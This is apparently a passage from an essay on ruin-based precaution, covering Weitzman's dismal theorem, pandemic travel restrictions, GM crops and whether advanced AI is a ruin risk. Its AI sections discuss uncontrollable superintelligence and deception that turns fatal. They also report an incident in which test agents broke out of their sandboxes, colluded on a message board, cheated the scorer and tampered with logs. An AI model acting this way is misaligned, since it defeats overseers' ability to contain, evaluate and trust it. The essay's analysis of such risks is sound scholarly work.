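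The model asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. Let C be future consumption, after climate damage, as a fraction of today's. Apart from ordinary discounting, the answer is the average of:

C^(−γ)

Here γ measures risk aversion, as in the utility functions for betting. Weitzman suggests a value of 2. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 4 times as much to a society that consumes half as much as today's, and 10,000 times as much to one that consumes a hundredth as much.

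If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known mean m and standard deviation s, the average is finite:

exp(−γm + γ²s²/2)

But nobody knows s, so researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. A careful forecast averages over all the values s might have, which turns the normal distribution into a Student-t. The probability that the logarithm of consumption falls by y now shrinks only as a power of y, while the value of an extra unit grows as e^(γy). The exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of them.

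Weitzman didn't think people should give up everything for the future. To make the average finite, he set a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. This value is roughly a hundred times a person's annual consumption. The value of civilisation's survival is presumably much greater per person, but nobody knows by how much. In the formal theorem, the average grows without limit as this value does.

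The choice of value matters a great deal even with no infinity in the calculation. Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life and takes γ to be 2. He gives the middle figure below, and his formulas give the other two:

| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption per person | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
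| 10,000 | 98% |

To apply the theorem to climate change, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. After allowing for further releases of carbon from warming soils, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) cites an estimate that, with 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors could be fatal. Weitzman called his probabilities "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and climate scientists have since narrowed the range of likely warming.

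### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His fuller response, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), identifies two assumptions behind the infinite result.

One assumption is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus objects that a society that valued consumption this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

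The other is that the tail is fat enough. If the chance that consumption falls below a small fraction x of its normal level shrinks in proportion to x^a, the average of C^(−γ) is finite when γ is less than a. Nordhaus estimated a from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were around 4, though the most extreme declines gave about 2.3. Weitzman's γ is 2, so the average is finite in every case, but at 2.3 the margin is small.

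These data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe. Every country in them could still trade with or receive aid from a functioning outside world, however badly its economy collapsed. They also contain no case of a global catastrophe, which is Weitzman's own reason for thinking that past data can't show the shape of the tail.

Nordhaus's stronger point is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't compare policies. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids from hitting, they would give no reason to prefer one policy to another, even if the expected loss from them were infinite.

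In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that real societies wouldn't pay an infinite amount, but he was concerned that the result still depends on how an economist chooses to limit the tail. He also rejected the suggestion that governments could wait and correct course later. About 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the atmosphere is still there after a century, and about 20% after a thousand years.

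Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from particular assumptions, but removing it leaves a calculation that depends heavily on unlikely disasters, as Weitzman argued. The two were closer on policy than their disagreement suggests. Weitzman wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis but to be open about how fragile the results are. Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when such analysis applies.

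Unlikely disasters can also play a large role in a finite calculation. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes about half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of 5% or less.

### The January 2020 note on the coronavirus

On 23 January 2020, the London policy institute Chatham House reported more than 500 confirmed cases of a new coronavirus in five countries, in a comment whose title advised concern but not panic (*New Coronavirus Outbreak*, 2020). Three days later, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, who had also co-written the 2014 paper, called for governments to restrict travel and other contact while they still knew little about the virus (*Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, 2020).

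They gave several reasons to think that early estimates were too low. Figures from past pandemics came from a world with fewer transport links. A few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections, and a small sample can easily miss them, so the average number of people each patient infects looks lower than it is. Deaths also come weeks after infections, which makes a new disease look less deadly at first.

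Norman and colleagues thought humanity was very likely to survive any single pandemic, including this one, but certain to die out eventually if it kept taking the same risk. Restricting movement would cost something, they wrote, but failing to do so would "eventually cost everything", in this outbreak or a later one. Extinction is certain only if vaccines and better surveillance do not reduce the hazard fast enough, and Norman and colleagues expected growing travel to increase the hazard.

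In early February the physician Krutika Kuppalli and a co-author counted more than 24,000 infections with the virus in 25 countries and over 490 deaths. The Utah Public Health Laboratory's *All for Naught* (2020) suggested that China's restrictions might have come slightly too late, because millions of people left Wuhan when the authorities announced them. Most governments restricted movement only in March, and the pandemic killed millions. Bar-Yam's institute later published advice on lockdowns and a plan to eliminate the virus within five to six weeks. According to The Currency's *Yaneer Bar-Yam*, he maintained that the pandemic had been predictable.

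The note was right about the danger and the need for speed. Its claim that practically all the uncertainty made the problem worse was less convincing. Doctors miss many mild cases early in an outbreak, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. This partly offsets the delay in deaths, which makes it look less deadly.

The advice also fits the 2014 paper. Taleb and colleagues warned there against fighting one threat with new interventions that might create others, but they favoured barriers that stop harm from spreading, and travel restrictions are such barriers.

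An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify early restrictions without assuming an infinite loss. If cases double every five days, an outbreak grows 64-fold in a month, so a government that waits for better evidence may face a much larger and more expensive problem. But the analysis must also include the cost of restricting travel for every outbreak that would have died out by itself, and one successful warning is little help in estimating that cost.

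## The objection that ruin-based precaution forbids too much

Critics of ruin-based precaution doubt that anyone could follow the rule in full. It requires people to refuse every action with a real chance of system-wide ruin, but every action may have such a chance, and so may doing nothing. A narrower policy, such as restricting travel at every new outbreak, will often restrict travel unnecessarily, but a government can at least carry it out.

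### When every option might end in ruin

Suppose one policy leaves a 50% chance of ruin and another a one-in-a-billion chance. Anyone would choose the safer policy. But if ruin is infinitely bad, both policies have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Lowering the chance of ruin doesn't reduce the expected loss unless the chance falls to zero.

Nobody can eliminate the risk of ruin. Ford gives the example of a catastrophic asteroid strike, which is always possible. He argues that if ruin is a special case, people should either drop everything else to work on asteroids or admit that they have no way to make decisions while one might hit.

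The best reply is to compare the chances of ruin directly instead of multiplying each by a value for ruin. A 50% chance of ruin is worse than a one-in-a-billion chance, however bad ruin is. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, build this into a formal theory. Each outcome gets one score for catastrophe and another for ordinary benefits, and the ordinary benefits matter only if two options tie on catastrophe. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

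In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) criticises this approach but grants that it satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of ruin is worth taking for a real gain, which supporters of the rule deny.

Comparing probabilities lets us rank the options, but it doesn't fully answer Ford. Someone who always prefers the lower chance of ruin would give up almost any benefit to reduce it by one in a trillion, so he would still drop everything else to work on asteroids and similar threats.

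### When refusing is also dangerous

Refusing a technology can cause deaths. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of genetically modified food. Many people believe that a ban could cause numerous deaths, with a small chance of many more, because modified food might be cheaper and healthier than ordinary food. Golden rice, one such crop, contains a precursor of vitamin A, a nutrient that many poor people lack.

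Taleb and colleagues reply with their comparison to Russian roulette, which is fair if there are safer ways to feed people. They note that adding vitamins to ordinary food is one alternative to golden rice. The comparison understates their case in one respect, because a roulette player risks only his own life. But it assumes the risk is large, which is the point in dispute. A poor man who should refuse a one-in-six chance of death for a fortune might reasonably accept a one-in-a-million chance.

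The reply also shows how strict the rule is. A famine is not ruin if the survivors can recover, so the rule forbids taking a real risk of ruin to prevent one, however many people it would kill.

The objection is stronger when refusing to act also risks ruin. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, the only protection would be to do something new. Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing the cause of a threat to adding an intervention, but people can't stop an asteroid by giving up an activity. Delaying advanced AI might similarly prolong other dangers that the AI could reduce.

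In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read accepts that precaution must cover inaction as well as action. He refuses to choose between genetically modified crops and heavy pesticide use, and recommends looking for safer alternatives such as older or organic farming methods. This is good advice when there is time to find an alternative. But once people compare the dangers of acting, not acting and trying something else, they are no longer banning every option that carries a risk of ruin.

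### Nature's record as a cut-off

Anyone who applies the rule needs a level of risk low enough to ignore. Otherwise, they might have to worry that scratching their nose could start a chain of events that ends life on Earth. Taleb and colleagues appeal to nature's long record to rule out such a chain of events.

Trillions of small disturbances a day for three billion years make about 10^24 disturbances. If each had carried an independent chance of ending life greater than about 3 in 10^24, life would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting this long. Its survival is therefore strong evidence that a small disturbance, such as scratching one's nose, is safe. But dividing a year into more disturbances doesn't make the year any safer. By the same 5% test, three billion years of survival rule out only annual risks above about one in a billion.

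People can ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of harm for most purposes, but not if the harm is ruin and ruin is infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues therefore have to give up either the claim that ruin is an infinite loss or the cut-off below which a probability is small enough to ignore.

Their record also covers all life, and humanity could die out in an event that many other species survived. They acknowledge that mass extinctions have occurred millions of years apart. The record of *Homo sapiens* is much shorter, and an annual risk of natural extinction as high as 1 in 87,000 remains plausible.

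Read rejects any numerical cut-off. He says that telling credible threats from mad ones takes judgement, and that nobody needs a formula to dismiss the revenge of a Giant Pumpkin. But people mostly disagree about risks with a plausible mechanism and a very low probability, where judgement is least reliable.

A numerical cut-off has a different problem, because small risks add up. A regulator who ignores every risk below one in a million could approve a thousand chemicals that each carry a risk of one in two million. Together they would carry a risk of about one in 2,000. Stefánsson points out that a precautionary rule may allow every chemical in a set but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact. To apply such a rule safely, a regulator has to account for every past and future decision.

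### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Sunstein criticises a broader principle, which requires regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He calls this principle "literally paralyzing" because regulation creates risks too. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

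He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they wrongly assume that nature is benign.

Taleb and colleagues answer that they trust nature because of its record, not because they think it is benign, and that Sunstein doesn't distinguish local harm from global ruin. That distinction answers most of his examples. Neither a bad drug nor a delay in approving a good one could destroy humanity, so governments can weigh the harms and benefits as usual.

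Nuclear power is a harder case. Taleb and colleagues want precaution against both large-scale nuclear power and climate change. If the world could replace coal quickly only by building many reactors, their rule would forbid both building them and continuing to burn coal.

Sunstein has a narrower rule of his own. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommends taking precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives several reasons:

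- People sometimes fail to see how large the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss is.
- Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.
- Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

One rule for choosing under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the $50 option. Gardiner restricts the rule to cases in which the threat is realistic, the worst outcome is unacceptable and the chooser cares little about the extra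 gain.

Sunstein finds maximin reasonable in such cases. He sees serious problems with it if the precaution is expensive, gives up a chance of enormous benefits or creates new risks of unknown size. He writes in *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) that it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy".

Officials can sometimes decide without using maximin or knowing exact probabilities. Sunstein notes that a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, since even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

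The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks Gardiner's restrictions limit maximin to choices that are too easy. If a precaution is cheap and certain to prevent catastrophe, most other decision rules recommend it too. The restricted rule avoids paralysis but gives little guidance when a precaution is expensive or dangerous.

### The likeness to Pascal's wager

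Blaise Pascal, who posed an early version of the gambler's ruin problem, also argued that people should believe in God even if they think his existence unlikely. The possible reward is infinite and what believers give up is finite, so any chance above zero that God exists is enough to justify belief. The claim that no benefit can justify a risk of infinite ruin has the same structure.

It also has the same weakness, because the arithmetic supports contradictory claims equally well. Someone might say that growing modified crops has a 1 in 10^15 chance of ending civilisation, and someone else might say the same of banning them, since the crops might one day prevent a global famine. Both would carry an infinite expected loss, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show which outcome is more likely.

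Beyleveld and Brownsword use the wager more favourably, to identify when precautionary reasoning is valid. They add that applying it takes difficult judgements about how undesirable each option is and whether the precaution is proportionate.

The comparison doesn't apply to a risk of several per cent, because the case for acting on such a risk doesn't depend on an infinite loss. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, not counting later generations. A one-in-a-trillion chance means 0.008 expected deaths, so it matters only to someone who gives enormous weight to the future. Evidence for a 5% risk is also easier to examine, and people are more likely to notice an opposing risk of similar size.

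People routinely pay to avoid risks of this order. According to Sunstein, most would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble has a slightly smaller expected loss. But an estimate of 5% still needs evidence, and the alternatives may be dangerous too.

### What the record of modified crops shows

In a 2014 review of earlier studies, the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that modified crops had, on average, cut pesticide use by 37%, raised yields by 22% and increased farmers' profits by 68%. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that the modified crops had caused environmental problems.

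The committee did find that insects and weeds had evolved resistance, which had become a major problem for farmers. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes losses from pest resistance as irreversible. These losses are not ruin, though, because farmers can switch to other crops and other ways of controlling pests.

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996. Even if the annual risk of ruin had been 1 in 13, the chance of surviving those thirty years would have been about one in ten. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the potato, whose successful introduction to Europe doesn't show that the next new crop will be harmless.

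But researchers have also looked for illness in people who eat modified crops and for damage to the surrounding environment. The absence of these problems is evidence against ruin if ruin would develop gradually from them, but it is little evidence if ruin would come suddenly and without warning.

The University of Georgia's Parrott Lab takes the 2014 paper to imply that modified genes would spread into other crops and produce a variety that farmers would plant worldwide. A new disease would then destroy that variety, and humanity would starve. The lab objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints.

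Taleb and colleagues say that understanding roulette takes a probabilist, not a carpenter, and that expertise in biology likewise can't replace expertise in probability. But a probabilist can't calculate the odds until he knows how the wheel works. For modified crops, that kind of information has to come largely from biologists.

The good record so far shows that a ban would have meant lower yields and more pesticide. It doesn't prove that caution in 2014 was a mistake, because refusing a round of Russian roulette is a good choice even if the chamber turns out to be empty.

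### One choice under several rules

Suppose a plant disease threatens the world's main food crops and might permanently destroy civilisation. Governments have five options, with these invented figures:

| Option | Total chance of ruin, per million | Part of that chance created by the option | Net benefit, apart from ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 0 | $0 |
| Plant a modified crop everywhere | 40 | 30 | $500 billion |
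| Plant it only in isolated regions | 20 | 5 | $300 billion |
| Switch to many conventional varieties | 15 | 0 | −$200 billion |
| Switch varieties and store years of food | 10 | 0 | −$4,000 billion |

If the original rule covers inaction, it forbids all five options. If it covers only new dangers that people create, it forbids the modified crop but permits carrying on as now, which is the most dangerous choice. Maximin cannot rank the options, because the worst outcome of each is ruin.

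**Minimise the total chance of ruin.** This rule favours storing food. It always gives an answer, but following it here means spending an extra $3,800 billion to reduce the risk from 15 to 10 in a million. Governments might reduce risk more by spending the money on another threat. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) uses lexical utilities to decide how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes. That makes the spending more effective, but ordinary benefits still count only when the chances of ruin are equal.

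A rule that puts survival first and benefits second, taken strictly, also requires storing food, because no two options have the same chance of ruin and so benefits would never be weighed. Governments could instead set a limit on the chance of ruin and choose the most beneficial option below it. With a limit of 50 in a million, they would plant the modified crop everywhere. With a limit of 30, they would plant it only in isolated regions. Under either limit, a risk just below it would count as harmless and one just above it as unacceptable, whatever the benefit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2019) proves several results showing how hard it is to make a precautionary rule consistent with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

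**Proportion and consistency.** Steel's version of the precautionary principle has two requirements, according to the review of his *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution, and it should favour cheaper precautions over more expensive ones. For example, Steel thinks climate change could be catastrophic, but that losing 1% to 3.5% of world output to a carbon tax would not be. His principle can therefore recommend the tax without also recommending against it.

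To apply Steel's requirements to the plant disease, governments need a particular principle. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) discusses one that restricts any activity with a scientifically plausible way of causing a catastrophe. This principle rules out the modified crop, which could itself cause ruin. Of the remaining precautions, switching to conventional varieties is the cheapest.

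This answer looks sensible, but it depends on the source of the risk as well as its size. Suppose conventional varieties left a total risk of 25 in a million instead of 15. Planting the modified crop in isolated regions would then be both safer and more profitable, yet the principle would still reject it. Steel allows different versions of the principle for different situations, so governments could choose a less strict one, but they would have to compare the total risks to know that they should. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Steel leaves "catastrophe" too vague for anyone to judge reliably what counts as one.

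An ordinary expected-value calculation instead requires a figure for the loss from ruin. If governments put it at $50,000 trillion, or about four centuries of current world output, each one-in-a-million chance of ruin adds $50 billion to the expected loss. Planting in isolated regions then has the lowest expected loss, at $700 billion, compared with $950 billion for switching to conventional varieties and $1,500 billion for planting the modified crop everywhere. Sunstein argues that it is worth paying to keep options open, so isolated planting may be better still if governments can stop it when they learn more.

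The best choice changes with the value of what ruin would destroy:

| Loss from ruin | Option with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below $10,000 trillion | Plant the modified crop everywhere |
| $10,000 trillion to $100,000 trillion | Plant it only in isolated regions |
| $100,000 trillion to $760,000 trillion | Switch to many conventional varieties |
| Above $760,000 trillion | Switch varieties and store years of food |

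In this example, each choice the repaired rules recommend is one that a risk-neutral government would also make if it put some finite value on avoiding ruin. Governments that stored food would be acting as if avoiding ruin were worth more than six thousand years of current world output. They might be right, but they would have to defend that figure to anyone who wanted to spend the money on something else.

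## Whether advanced AI fits the ruin argument

In the plant-disease example, governments knew how likely each option was to end civilisation. Nobody has such figures for advanced AI, but some writers already treat it as a ruin problem. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy do so in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They think building even a relatively safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would be like playing roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber".

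A complete argument from ruin against building such systems has five premises:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would be absorbing.
2. The chance of such a failure is not negligible.
3. Developers will take that chance repeatedly.
4. Each new system adds some risk of its own.
5. Refusing to build the systems does not carry an equal risk of ruin.

Hunt and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't need repetition. In their version of Russian roulette, five of the six chambers are loaded, so the first pull is fatal 83% of the time and the number of later pulls hardly matters. Repetition matters most to people who think each new system carries only a small risk.

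### Failures that nobody could reverse

Hunt and Yampolskiy believe that people who lost control of a superintelligent AI could not regain it, because copies would be running on many computers and the AI would have prepared for any attempt to unplug it. They also believe that people could not guarantee control in advance, because that would require explaining the AI's choices, predicting them, and checking that the explanations and predictions were right. People can't fully explain what today's systems do, and predicting how a far cleverer system would pursue its goals would take a mind as good as its own.

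This doesn't prove that control is impossible. Airline passengers can predict where a plane will land without predicting the pilot's every adjustment, because they know where the pilot means to go. But nobody can yet verify an AI's goals so easily. Hunt and Yampolskiy also hold that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when so much is at stake, but no policy offers anything better. Even a worldwide ban could fail if one government secretly broke it.

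Taleb has been less worried about AI than about genetically modified crops. In an interview from about 2024, *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that he had problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution. He said that people can shut down a computer, and that a robot that can't climb stairs is not about to take over the world. Walker replied that AI might learn to do AI research and improve itself, which would make problems such as robotics much easier to solve. Taleb answered "let's see if it can do that", and said that people could impose constraints if it did.

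Some robots can already climb stairs. More importantly, Taleb's advice to wait fits poorly with his 2014 paper, which put the burden of proof on a technology's proponents because evidence of ruin comes too late to use. He might defend the advice with a distinction he made in the same interview between research on modified crops, which he accepts, and their release into nature. That distinction is harder to apply to AI, because a system can act on the outside world while its developer is still testing it.

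Other sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that the damage would be total. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, says he signed a 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" even though he did not believe that AI could cause extinction. He thinks the risk is similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and deserves serious attention but not panic. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviews a book of the same name. He suspects that practical bottlenecks would prevent the book's scenario, in which an AI covers the Earth with self-replicating machines within hours or days, but he still wants governments to be more cautious.

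Bottlenecks would make recovery more likely by giving people more time to respond, but a gradual loss of human influence could also become permanent. The premise that some failures would be absorbing is therefore plausible for systems much stronger than today's, but it depends on how well people could still resist those systems.

### How likely such a failure is

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. The safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic puts the risk to humanity at 50% by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Hunt recalls a friendly argument with Yampolskiy, who thought safety research might raise the odds of producing an AI that people could control from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more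 likely. Fortune (2025) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable.

Cowen, who would refuse the doubling button without calculating, also distrusts calculation about AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism". He writes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, so every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together, so people who keep thinking about the future talk themselves into pessimism.

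The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023); "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't make the chance that they kill everyone 1%, because the items need not be equally likely.

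Past frequencies don't settle the matter either. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed humanity. But he also counts about a dozen cases where a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one, such as *Homo erectus* from *Homo habilis*, and says the new species wiped out the earlier one every time. The first record suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so choosing between them requires an argument.

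Alexander is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety, but his rule for total ignorance, giving a statement a probability of 50%, is not much better than treating it as such evidence. A person who has no idea whether humanity will die out, flourish or muddle along can't give each outcome 50%. Alexander's estimate of a 33% chance of extinction comes from thinking about the question at length, and other people who have done so disagree with him. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk* pointed out that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. By that standard, neither Cowen's "distant possibility" nor Hunt's one in a trillion is agnostic.

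Some philosophers think the danger is remote because superintelligence is remote. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than people, so predictions that this will happen by 2030 are baseless. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that the same reasoning would rule out predicting any new technology, because anyone who could fully describe a future invention would already be close to having it.

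*Why machines will still not rule the world* goes further and holds that general AI is impossible, because human intelligence is a non-ergodic process that nobody can model adequately. The paper does not accept high test scores as evidence against this. One of its examples is an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. But some of those flaws made tests reject correct solutions, so the model was better than its score. The audit also found that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which would make scores too high. In any case, a machine doesn't need to reproduce human intelligence to be dangerous.

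In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests a rule for when experts disagree: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many patients for heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one is much worse. Price therefore criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. Its editors would have needed to be nearly certain that the risk was negligible, and they had no comparable body of expertise behind them.

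Price takes a rough upper limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. The figure is hard to apply to AI without knowing what corresponds to a flight. A limit of one in ten million for each model that developers release would allow a thousand times as much risk as the same limit for a thousand models together. Price's rule is also about which risks deserve attention. It strongly supports investigating a 1% risk of extinction, but whether to refuse the technology depends on its benefits and on the dangers of doing without it.

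### Whether the risk adds up

Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling superintelligence would take "a perpetual safety machine" that never slips once, however advanced the AI becomes. He concludes that a pause isn't enough and that a permanent ban is needed. But a slip causes ruin only if nobody can recover from it, and even an endless series of fatal risks doesn't make ruin certain if the risk in each period falls fast enough.

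*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, part of an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, describes progress in AI as a series of "next steps of unknown magnitude", one of which may start a rapid slide out of control. The reply in that exchange is that rates estimated from historical trends have at least some basis, while appeals to uncertainty offer none. Describing progress this way also suggests that one step matters far more than the others. If so, AI may be closer to a one-time danger, like the risky operation Bostrom compares it to, than to a daily game of roulette.

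Suppose the next release of an AI system has a 0.25% chance of causing ruin. That chance could arise in several ways, with very different consequences for a long series of releases:

| Source of the risk | First release | First 40 releases | First 400 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent risk in every release | 0.25% | 9.5% | 63% |
| A 0.25% chance of a shared flaw that is fatal at once | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
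| A 10% chance of a shared flaw that becomes fatal at one of the first 40 releases, all equally likely | 0.25% | 10% | 10% |

The delayed flaw is the most worrying pattern for AI. A tendency to deceive might do little harm in a weak system but become fatal in one strong enough to get away with it. After 20 safe releases, the chance that this flaw exists has fallen from 10% to 5.3%, but the risk from the next release has risen slightly, to 0.26%. Over the first 40 releases, nobody could distinguish this pattern from independent risks by counting safe releases. But the remedy is different, because finding and correcting a shared flaw would remove the whole risk at once.

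A developer that reports on one release at a time could accurately call the risk of each one "low". The risk per release is 0.25% in all three cases, but the total risk over 400 releases ranges from 0.25% to 63%. To estimate the total, a reader also needs to know how many releases the developer expects, what causes of failure those releases might share, and when the developer would stop.

Comparing each release with the one before can also hide a rise in risk. If a developer allows each system to be up to 10% riskier than its predecessor, the risk can grow 45-fold over 40 releases, and each report could truthfully describe the increase as small. A fixed limit on the total risk of the series would prevent this if someone could estimate each release's risk well enough to enforce the limit.

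### What the break-in at Hugging Face showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

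The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

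People recovered from the incident. Hugging Face survived, and outsiders reconstructed much of what the agents had done. The incident included some of the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish: an initial failure, its spread from one agent to many, and the failure of some safeguards. It did not reach the step where people lose the ability to put things right.

The break-in is good evidence about present systems. It counts against the assumption that agents stay where their developers put them, and weakens Taleb's reassurance that a computer program can't affect the world outside. It also shows that agents of this strength can cause a serious breach without causing ruin. But people would probably have recovered from it whether or not much stronger agents will one day do irreparable harm, so the recovery does little to show whether they will.

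The break-in was one of many similar incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes others at the AI developer Anthropic, and dozens more that METR had documented across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the worst ones and how those motives arose in training. The answers would help show whether the risks share a cause. If one training practice caused most of the incidents, changing it would make many systems safer, but if the causes were unrelated, each new system would carry its own risk.

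Such investigations are limited by the access that companies allow. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the *Brief independent investigation* criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the powers of the American agency that examines air crashes. The comparison is apt because aviation became safe partly through people learning from accidents and near misses. AI developers can learn in the same way only from recoverable failures, so they lose a chance to prevent an unrecoverable one when such a failure goes unexplained.

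### Whether refusing is safer

Cowen's better argument is that people can't choose "ongoing stasis" over AI, because a long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He thinks turning AI down would expose them to the same upheaval without AI's benefits, which might include help with other existential risks. He also sees no prospect of international cooperation and expects that an American delay would let China take the lead.

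The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach makes a similar case in Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He rates climate change, supervolcanoes and humanity's failure to act in the interest of its survival as greater dangers than runaway AI. Supervolcanoes are a weak example, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that all natural causes together are unlikely to carry more than about a 0.1% risk of extinction per century. Dangers that people create are a better example, but AI might increase some of those, such as the risk of engineered diseases.

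The effect of refusing to build advanced AI depends on who refuses. Suppose five developers each create an independent 1% risk of ruin, for a total of 4.9%. If one stops, the total falls to 3.9%. But if the other four then hurry to win its customers and their risks rise to 1.25% each, the total returns to 4.9%. If all five stop, the risk disappears. An argument for a worldwide ban therefore does not automatically justify one company or country stopping alone, and someone who thinks a ban is unattainable may have good reason to favour safer development.

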